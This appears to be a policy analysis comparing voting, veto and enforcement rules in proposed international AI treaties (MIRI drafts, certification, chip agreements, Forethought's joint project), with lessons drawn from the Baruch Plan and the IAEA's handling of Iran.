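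The United States could still obstruct the process. It could reject proposed inspectors, or persuade five other members to stay away with it, which would leave nine present and no quorum. It could also refuse entry to inspectors. That would be a clear breach, but the council has no force of its own, and many of the states it might ask to impose sanctions depend on American trade or protection. The majority rule would give China an official finding and perhaps allies for a response, but it would not ensure that the training run stopped.

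Under the November draft, the United States can block the council's consensus on the inspection, the finding, the orders and the call for sanctions. This gives two countries the protection that every losing party had under GATT. A complaint against either country would have a formal outcome only if that country accepted it.

China would keep several other ways to check compliance and respond to violations. The draft protects independent verification by both governments, including by satellite and other remote sensing, and bans deliberate attempts to hide activities from these methods. The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives. Members must also offer asylum to people who report violations, so an American engineer could take the evidence abroad.

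Joint on-site approval gives China a more direct form of pressure. Its inspectors can refuse to approve any declared American run above 10²² FLOP, and the draft does not limit their reasons. China could therefore hold up all such training, without a vote or finding, until the United States opened the suspected site. If the United States went ahead anyway, Chinese inspectors would be there to see it. But China could not use its approval power to block training at a secret site directly, only as leverage to gain access.

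China could also act alone by restricting trade or, as a last resort, taking protective actions. If it used force, the council would have to review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. China could then block a finding against itself, as the United States had blocked the finding that might have made force unnecessary. Under the September draft, a majority could make a finding against either country.

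Under the November draft, the United States and China must both sign off before declared training above 10²² FLOP can start, and both must vote for an inspection before it can start. Either country can therefore block declared training, but it can also block the inspection of a suspected violator. This makes the draft strict about activity that states declare but weak about activity that the United States or China hides. The draft relies on intelligence agencies to make up for this weakness. According to the draft, those agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but it is less certain that they could find sites with 1,000. Varda's cluster of about 2,000 falls between those sizes, and would be even harder to find inside a large military base.

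### What happens on day 31?

Suppose researchers discover a method that lets developers build the same model with a tenth of the computation. The director-general then makes an emergency update that lowers the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The update binds every member immediately, so a developer partway through a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP has to stop.

The update also affects Article XII. Both drafts presume that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A legal training run could therefore become grounds for protective action within a day, without any state having voted on the new limit. The conditions of necessity and last resort would still apply, but the acting state would be the first to judge whether it had met them.

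Under the September draft, the council has 30 days to approve the change. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes would keep the limit at 10²³ FLOP. If the council rejects the change or cannot assemble a quorum, the limit returns to 10²⁴ on day 31. A developer that had waited could then complete a new run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about three days with Varda's chips.

Under the November draft, an emergency update that lowers a limit lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. It might end sooner, because each country can veto decisions of the technical body, which the director-general heads. The draft does not specify whether this veto applies to an emergency update during those 30 days, and a country that opposed the update would claim that it does.

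However, the lapse would change less than it seems, because a run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would still need approval from both countries' inspectors. If China wanted to keep the lower limit, it could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above 10²³ FLOP in any member state. The stricter of the two governments would therefore set the effective limit for declared training.

This would not work for smaller runs. If the director-general lowered the reporting threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP and the change lapsed, runs between the two figures would need no approval, and inspectors would have nothing to refuse. The same is true of the limit on unmonitored clusters, which the authors say might need to fall from 16 H100s to 8. These small runs matter more as training becomes more efficient.

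Neither draft prevents the director-general from issuing the same update again on day 31. A director-general who was sure of the danger might renew it every month, making a temporary power permanent. Under the September draft, the council could remove the director-general by a two-thirds vote. Under the November draft, both countries would have to agree to the removal, although either could try to veto each renewal. Adding a sentence on whether updates can be renewed would prevent this dispute.

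The director-general's office could also fall vacant. The term is four years, renewable once, but the November draft requires the United States and China to agree on every appointment and does not provide for a caretaker. Either country could therefore avoid emergency updates by rejecting every candidate. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working for a similar reason.

### Why the second draft gives up majority voting

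Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making power should reflect where AI is developed. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and neither would rely on a third party's assurance that the other was complying. The draft therefore leaves most verification to the two countries' own agencies and gives the technical body only the functions that the parties have to share. A small council also makes the agreement easier to adjust.

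The double veto is also meant to protect the limits, since pressure from one government cannot relax them, but it also lets one government block stricter limits. Both drafts restrict research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains make a fixed threshold less effective over time.

The authors expect states to adopt the agreement gradually and outline six stages, starting with a joint declaration on responsible AI, then secure channels and advance notice of large training runs. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. The powers in the draft treaty take effect only in the fourth.

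### Would the great powers accept a majority?

The September draft would require more of the United States and China than the UN does. Eight council members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese military site or lower the training limit, even if both countries voted against it. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

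Majority voting offers China and the United States something in return, because each could inspect its rival without the rival's consent. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many votes a government thinks it can win. The two countries cannot both expect a reliable majority, and the one that expects to lose would probably insist on a veto.

Domestic politics could weaken either design. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a different treaty proposal, argues that the proposal would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party system works. The objection is also relevant to MIRI's drafts, since both depend on each government to create or empower an agency that will punish the country's own researchers.

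### Would everyone else accept two rulers?

The November draft solves the great powers' problem in a way that disadvantages other members. France, for example, could not train a model with 10²³ FLOP on its own territory without American and Chinese approval, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside French research organisations. The two governments could also amend the treaty without asking France. If France objected to the changes, it could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

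Scher and colleagues reply that most countries would join once they understood the danger, and that members would gain security and access to AI chips. Sanctions could persuade some of the rest. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances between former enemies against a common threat. The comparison makes unequal power easier to understand, but it works only if other governments also see superintelligence as a common threat. Governments that don't will see the agreement as two rivals arranging to control their technology.

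The council can admit more members, which would answer part of the complaint, but each new member would also gain a veto. If each member has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, as in the earlier example, expanding from two members to five would cut the chance of agreement from 90 to 77 per cent. Admitting members without a veto would avoid this reduction but would require amending the draft.

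### Could authorised force cause a war?

A state that uses force under Article XII decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the review comes afterwards. That judgement could be wrong, because a large cluster might be running permitted services and its owner might refuse inspection only to protect military secrets. Leaders who feared an attack might also hide their data centres better or speed up a forbidden project, which would make both the evidence and the treaty less reliable.

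Scher and colleagues answer that states will act against a grave threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the conditions for action in advance. They argue that clear consequences deter violations and that limits on targets and duration make abuse harder. They also hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for the council.

That last hope is more realistic under the September draft, where a majority can order an inspection before anyone resorts to force. Under the November draft, if the United States or China suspected the other of a violation, it would know from the start that the other could block every ruling, so it would have little reason to wait. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if the other attacks its data centres.

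## How do licensing, certification and joint-project designs divide the powers?

MIRI's drafts would halt progress at the frontier, and as a last resort they let states attack one another's data centres. Several other designs would let frontier development continue under conditions, so the penalty for a breach can be milder, such as the loss of a licence, a market or a supply of chips. Most of these designs explain what would happen after a breach but not how members would vote on whether one had occurred.

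### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would write minimum standards with national regulators and developers, and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and puts the weakest on a "grey" or "black" list.

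The standards could require each country to license the training of models above a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Varda's data centre, with the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, would need a licence, and its operator could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. If the operator did, Varda's own regulator would punish it under Varda's law.

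If the regulator did nothing, the international organisation could withdraw Varda's certificate. Certified countries would then stop importing goods made using Varda's AI, and could also stop selling chips to Varda. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country can get a certificate only if its own law already contains these trade restrictions.

This condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather leave the cost of punishing a cheat to others. The restrictions apply by default, and governments would have to act to avoid them, much as with reverse consensus at the WTO. But this also makes the decision to withdraw a certificate much more contentious, because governments that trade heavily with Varda would have no later chance to soften the penalty.

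Trager and colleagues do not choose a voting rule for that decision. They list ways to give some states more influence, including votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats, and consensus, which they think favours powerful states in practice. For the governing board, they suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time. They also want seats for states without frontier developers. They leave open whether the organisation should be part of the UN, a private non-profit, or a partnership between governments and companies. They do not explain how a country could contest losing its certificate.

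The missing voting rule also matters for rule-making. A new standard would not legally bind a country that disliked it, but a country that did not comply would lose its certificate and, with it, access to markets. The organisation could therefore tighten its rules without asking countries to ratify an amendment. For a small exporter, this might have much the same effect as a binding majority vote.

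Secrecy also makes standards harder to set. To choose a good compute threshold, the organisation needs to know how efficient the best training methods are, but governments will not want rivals to learn those methods through the organisation. A state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, though Trager and colleagues accept that other states may find such advice less persuasive.

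Border controls are another weak point because a customs officer inspecting a pump cannot tell whether a model trained in Varda helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They exclude military AI, arguing that civilian regulation is easier to agree on and could serve as a testing ground.

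In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that agreement among a few major players might be enough to start the scheme, because their trade rules would give other countries a reason to join. The fuller proposal warns of the reverse, that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to drop the mandatory restrictions.

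### Refusing to sell chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and help other countries benefit from AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would apply pressure earlier in the supply chain by forbidding members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. The pairing is modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards.

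The safeguards would grow out of the existing work of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield expects these institutes to agree first on good testing practice and later on common standards. The agency would begin by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct, and might eventually send inspectors. He warns that this could take a long time, as it did for the IAEA, which agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

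Belfield gives neither the agency nor the chip agreement a voting rule. He refers to countries that "have not been determined to be compliant" without saying who decides. If the agency decides, members need some way to settle disagreements before exports stop. If each exporting country decides for itself, the sanction could be very quick, because many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies. The Netherlands, for example, could on its own block sales of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But then a supplier protecting its own interests would be making the decision, and the buyer would have no obvious place to appeal.

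An embargo would also do little to stop the run in Varda, which already has its chips and needs only 70 days. It would still be a strong threat to a country's future plans. Belfield argues that companies cannot stockpile chips for long, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

Controls inside the chips could act faster. In one version, each chip slows down or stops if its co-processor's digital certificate is not regularly renewed. In another, a frontier training run cannot start until every party to the agreement has approved it cryptographically. Belfield compares the second version to handing out vetoes. Either method would build part of the voting rule into the hardware, so negotiators would have to decide who held the keys before factories made the chips. The technology needs more development, and it would not affect chips that Varda bought earlier.

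Belfield expects the agency to consist mainly of US allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to American export controls and fears of espionage. China's absence would make agreement easier but leave one of the two leading AI countries outside the agency. Countries that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might also resent rules written by exporters. Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. He replies that the export controls exist anyway, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access.

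Both proposals also assume that countries with leading developers will regulate them at home. Belfield relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the United States has few AI rules of its own, an agency would have little to harmonise with other countries' rules.

### Safety institutes that could pause a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends a conditional treaty that gives the safety institutes a larger role. A developer could train a model above a compute threshold only if audits did not find an unacceptable risk. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

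The institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. They or other public bodies would test models at intervals during training, while accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and management. The same specialists would therefore both make the rules and gather the facts, and they could lower a threshold without convening a diplomatic conference. These appointed officials would also have more freedom than the European Commission has, because no parliament or council of governments could object to the new threshold.

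The paper is less clear about who can stop a model. According to its abstract, the network of institutes would have authority to pause development, but in its detailed recommendations the institutes would judge the risk and governments would be responsible for making sure the developer paused. Under the latter arrangement, a government that wanted its own company to continue could ignore the institutes' finding, and the recommended provisions include no penalty for doing so.

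Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear what happens when the institutes are undecided. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer must wait for approval. But they make the duty to pause depend on a finding that the model does pose such a risk. If the evidence is mixed, the developer would have to stop the run under the first rule but could continue it under the second.

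The evidence will probably be mixed, because testing is still immature. The British institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe, as other high-risk industries do, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

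The treaty also lacks a rule for disagreements between institutes. Suppose ten institutes test a model independently. Each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. With these invented figures, the choice of rule would greatly affect how often dangerous models are caught and safe ones are wrongly rejected.

| Objections needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
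|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 65% |
| Three | 99% | 7% |
| Six | 63% | 0.01% |
| Ten | 0.6% | Almost zero |

A majority rule would miss more than a third of the dangerous models, and letting any one institute impose a pause would stop most of the safe ones. Requiring three objections works much better here. In practice, institutes that used the same tests would make the same mistakes, so a larger network would help less than it does in the table.

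Limited access to models could further reduce the number of real votes. Some tests require a model's weights and security clearance, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. The network's decision on an American model might depend on an American agency's report, which Chinese officials would have little reason to trust. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

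### Agreeing on the details later

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose a different form for their 2024 proposal, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would first sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and obligations, and then negotiate the details in separate protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, the proposal lists nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing AI's benefits, addressing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about advanced AI.

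The proposal sorts development by risk. Only an international joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. A later protocol would have to define these levels with numbers or tests, and governments would have to decide who applied them. Signing the framework convention would commit governments to its aims without settling who identifies breaches or what the consequences are.

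A framework convention sets out general commitments and leaves the details to later protocols. This makes it easier for states to join, and it suits a subject where some questions are better understood than others. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars who support a framework convention for AI, warn that it could remain too general. They would list the planned protocols in the convention, with deadlines for negotiating them, and create the institution and its verification methods at the start.

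Experience with climate change suggests that leaving important decisions to later agreements is risky. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol came into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The parties to the convention have also never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus. An AI convention that left voting rules for later could also end up deciding by consensus, even if its founders did not want to.

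A state that dislikes a protocol can refuse to join it but cannot stop other states from adopting it among themselves, provided the convention's rules let them open it for signature. This avoids one kind of veto, but it is only a partial solution for frontier AI, because a strict protocol without the United States or China would leave out many of the developers it was meant to restrain.

### Leaving regulation to states

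Some scholars think even a framework convention is too ambitious at present. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, point to rivalry between the great powers, differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and the slow pace of negotiating and ratifying treaties. They would instead strengthen the existing collection of summits, standards bodies and UN initiatives. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick expect short-term progress to consist of declarations and shared norms, with different states taking part in different forums. Roberts and colleagues would add an expert body to identify common goals and help organisations exchange information.

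On this view, international bodies write voluntary guidance, and national governments make the binding rules, find breaches and punish companies. No state can impose a new duty on another or veto its laws. The approach also fits the fact that governments already hold most of the practical power to regulate, since they have the courts, the police and the authority to enter a data centre.

Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty because the possible harms are severe and cross borders. Trager and colleagues add that governments may relax their rules to help their own companies compete, and others may follow. Norms can discourage this, but they give other states no agreed response when a government decides an advantage is worth some criticism. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for risks that grow slowly or stay within one country than for a race between two governments.

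Voluntary standards can also be a first step towards certification. The bodies that manage internet domain names and publish industrial standards became influential without a treaty. If importing countries later made an AI standard a condition of trade, it would gain most of the force of a binding rule without any change to its text.

An existing organisation could take on this task. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, for instance, could adopt a certification standard by a two-thirds vote, and its members could write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Those restrictions would limit access to the Chinese market but not the American one. France has considered a more ambitious body. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 Paris summit, called for a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. For either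 organisation, states would still have to decide what vote would be needed to withdraw a certificate and who could hear an appeal.

### A joint project

A more centralised group of proposals would have states build the most advanced models together. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium, and their treaty's members would review the threshold for regulation at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues deliberately give an international laboratory no such exemption, so under their treaty it would face the same audits as a company.

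The most detailed voting rules are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the design as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members received votes in proportion to the money they invested.

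The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and would have to accept checks to confirm that those models could not meaningfully automate AI research. China could join later as an ordinary member.

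Non-member states would be in "good standing" if they did not train above the limit without permission and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some of the models, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. The draft treaty mentions "members that are not in good standing", but does not explain whether or how a member could lose its benefits.

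Votes depend on ownership shares. The United States has 52 per cent, and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is for all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, which include enforcing the agreement, amending it, deploying a model, and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing, need two thirds.

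### Can anyone outvote the United States?

Suppose the project accuses Varda, a non-member, of training a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the United States proposes to remove Varda's good standing. The draft does not make entirely clear whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. If it does, the result depends on who has bought the 23 per cent, because companies and individuals receive profits but no votes.

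| Owners of the 23 per cent | How members count two thirds | Votes needed | Can the US pass the proposal alone? | Votes that others need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Of all equity | 66.7 out of 100 | No, it needs 14.7 more | More than 33.3 |
| Companies | Of equity that carries votes | 51.3 out of 77 | Yes | They cannot block it |
| Companies | Of all equity | 66.7 out of a possible 77 | No, it needs 14.7 more | More than 10.3 |

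If governments own all the equity on sale, the United States and the other founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass the proposal. The remaining countries hold 33 per cent, just too little to block it, so they would need at least one founder to join them in opposing the United States. If all the non-founders objected, one founder with more than about a third of a percentage point would be enough. If all eight other founders objected, non-founders with a little over 18.3 percentage points would be enough.

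The draft requires a two-thirds "vote share" but does not specify how to treat non-voting shares. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the members count only voting shares, the American share rises to 67.5 per cent, enough for the United States to meet the threshold alone. The same could happen on the project's first day, before it has sold any of these shares.

The summary of Forethought's proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Any four founders could therefore block a decision against Varda, however small their investments. But the draft treaty text leaves this condition out. In the second case in the table, that text would let the American government remove Varda's good standing, or amend the treaty, without the support of any ally.

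If other members instead accused the United States of breaking the rules, they would have at most 48 per cent of the vote, too little to pass an ordinary decision, let alone an enforcement decision. The rules would bind every member, but the project could not find the United States in breach without American consent.

The draft lets the project change the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP as technology develops. Because this change is not on the list of major decisions, it apparently needs only a simple majority, while enforcing the limit needs two thirds. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which enforcement is quick and rule-making is slow. The United States could lower the limit for everyone on its own, though other members might argue that the change was an amendment and needed a larger majority.

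Forethought also tries to limit American power by physical means. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. If possible, the founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the full weights. These protections could matter more than the votes, because they could work even after the United States had decided to ignore the treaty. The rules for using the switches are important, because a founder who can use them alone has a veto over the entire project, but if the founders must act together, the United States can refuse.

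Forethought defends the American majority as a concession needed to get the United States to join, since the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely. It suggests that the other founders form a coalition first to bargain for better terms. Belfield, who also discusses a US-led project with allies, agrees that the allies have leverage through their chip companies, energy and researchers. But he doubts that they could credibly go ahead alone, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

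### Speed, vetoes and outsiders

The table compares what each design could do about Varda and how it would treat states without frontier developers.

| Design | What could stop the run within 70 days? | Who could block a response? | What would states without developers get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Varda's regulator, if it were willing | Unclear without a voting rule | Market access, help with monitoring and some board seats |
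| Chip agreement | Controls built into the chips | Whoever held the keys, or unclear without a voting rule | Chips if they complied, and a share of the benefits |
| Conditional treaty | Varda's government, after the institutes' finding | Varda's government | Influence if they had an institute or shared one |
| Framework convention | Nothing until a protocol came into force | Any state could stay outside a protocol | A seat in the negotiations |
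| Forethought's project | Perhaps the threat of losing AI-related trade | The United States and, under the summary's rule, any four founders | Some profits, paid access and very few votes |
| Norms and national law | Varda's regulator, if it were willing | Varda's government | A voice in forums that they joined |

None of these designs would reliably stop a run that Varda's own government supported, unless the chips contained working controls. They are more convincing against a private developer that breaks the rules in a country willing to enforce them. A national regulator can act within days under its own law, without waiting for an international vote. Certification gives the regulator a reason to act, because the whole country would lose trade if it did not.

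Forethought's project creates a conflict of interest that the other designs mostly avoid. The same body would train the most powerful models, approve or refuse its competitors' training runs, and decide who had broken the limit. Its own development would follow a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote share of members, but no outside inspector could stop it. A separate agency or network of institutes could provide that check, as long as the project's largest owner did not also control the agency.

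The project would also give most countries almost no say. Half of the 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, Kenya would have about 0.06 per cent of the equity and the United States more than 800 times as much. India, the most populous country, would receive about 0.9 per cent from this pool. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get board seats, so India would have to buy shares to get one. Forethought calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

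Certification would serve these countries better, since the organisation would monitor companies for governments that could not afford to do it themselves. But they would still have to accept someone else's standards or lose important markets. Trager and colleagues recognise that a small group of allied countries could set up a system faster and share secrets more easily, but that the system would have less legitimacy and countries outside the group would be less likely to comply. They therefore suggest that a small group could apply stricter standards among its members while a wider organisation enforced a common minimum.

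## Can an international body enforce its rules against a powerful member?

Enforcement against a state can fail in three ways. The body may never establish that the state broke a rule, it may establish a breach but impose no penalty, or it may impose a penalty that has no effect. All three have happened under treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and greenhouse gases. Those treaties use very different voting rules, so their history helps show which failures a better voting rule could prevent.

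### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and search for secret ones. The US would give up its bombs once the controls were working. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators.

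Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch as saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called the exception "unrealistic".

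The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal a few days later. According to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring existing stocks to be destroyed. The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the US still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the US to disarm before anyone knew whether inspections worked. The Soviet government also expected to lose most votes in a UN full of American allies, and the veto was its main protection.

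The Soviet Union might have rejected the Baruch Plan even if Baruch had kept the veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original American proposals, thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and would end any chance of Soviet acceptance. Even after a vote to punish a great power, someone would have had to carry out the punishment, and that could have meant war.

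At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members backed a report based on the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work.

### From an inspector's report to UN sanctions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the Security Council veto in place and put most of its duties on weaker states. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have no such duty, although they open some civilian sites voluntarily. The treaty's record therefore offers much less evidence about enforcement against powerful countries than about enforcement against countries such as Iran, which may have powerful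 allies.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how a case proceeds. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can then formally find the state non-compliant and report it to the Security Council, either together or in separate steps. Under the IAEA's Statute, a finding needs only a majority of the members present and voting, and no government has a veto. Sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where the permanent members do have a veto.

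Under majority voting, the board had found six countries in non-compliance by 2022, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). They were Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

### Iran's two referrals

In September 2005, the IAEA's board found that Iran had repeatedly broken its safeguards agreement. The board waited until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). Russia and China had abstained on the finding, but Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists both among the countries that voted for the referral. Neither vetoed sanctions in the Security Council, which imposed the first set in December 2006, 15 months after the board's finding.

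Iran kept enriching uranium for years, but in 2015 it accepted strict limits in return for relief from sanctions, under an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. The UN's sanctions probably helped bring this about, though separate American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks caused much of the economic damage. The US left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

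On 12 June 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board made a new finding that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material was itself non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, but it did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. The board again postponed the report to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the US joined in, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

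The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding and during another war. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral needed a separate resolution. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a finding to June 2026, when the board passed a further resolution about Iran's uranium, but the text of the original finding is from June 2025.) This time Russia and China voted against the referral. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) noted that sanctions were unlikely because both countries could veto them.

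The voting rules were the same in 2006 and 2026, but Russian and Chinese policy had changed. Sanctions are therefore possible despite the veto, but they depend on whether any of the five permanent members will protect the accused state at the time.

### The snapback clause

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto a proposal to impose sanctions. The governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement foresaw this problem, and Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the agreement, contained a "snapback" clause. Under the clause, the Council had to vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, so a permanent member that wanted them back could restore them with its veto.

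According to the United Nations record of the resolution, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". If no member proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the Council had not adopted such a resolution within 30 days, six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force. Neither the Council nor the IAEA had to find a breach first.

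Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the agreement by six months to allow more time for talks. Their proposal also received four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

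The table compares the main votes on Iran. The IAEA's board votes in private, so its recent vote counts come from diplomats, as reported in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Date | Body and proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA board: find non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Passed |
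| 4 February 2006 | IAEA board: report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passed |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board: find non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Passed |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council: keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council: extend the agreement by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passed |
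| 17 September 2026 | Security Council: renew the panel monitoring sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 October 2026 | Security Council: adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |

The last two rows have the same figures but opposite results. Russia and China cast the only two negative votes each time, but a permanent member cannot veto a procedural decision such as the agenda.

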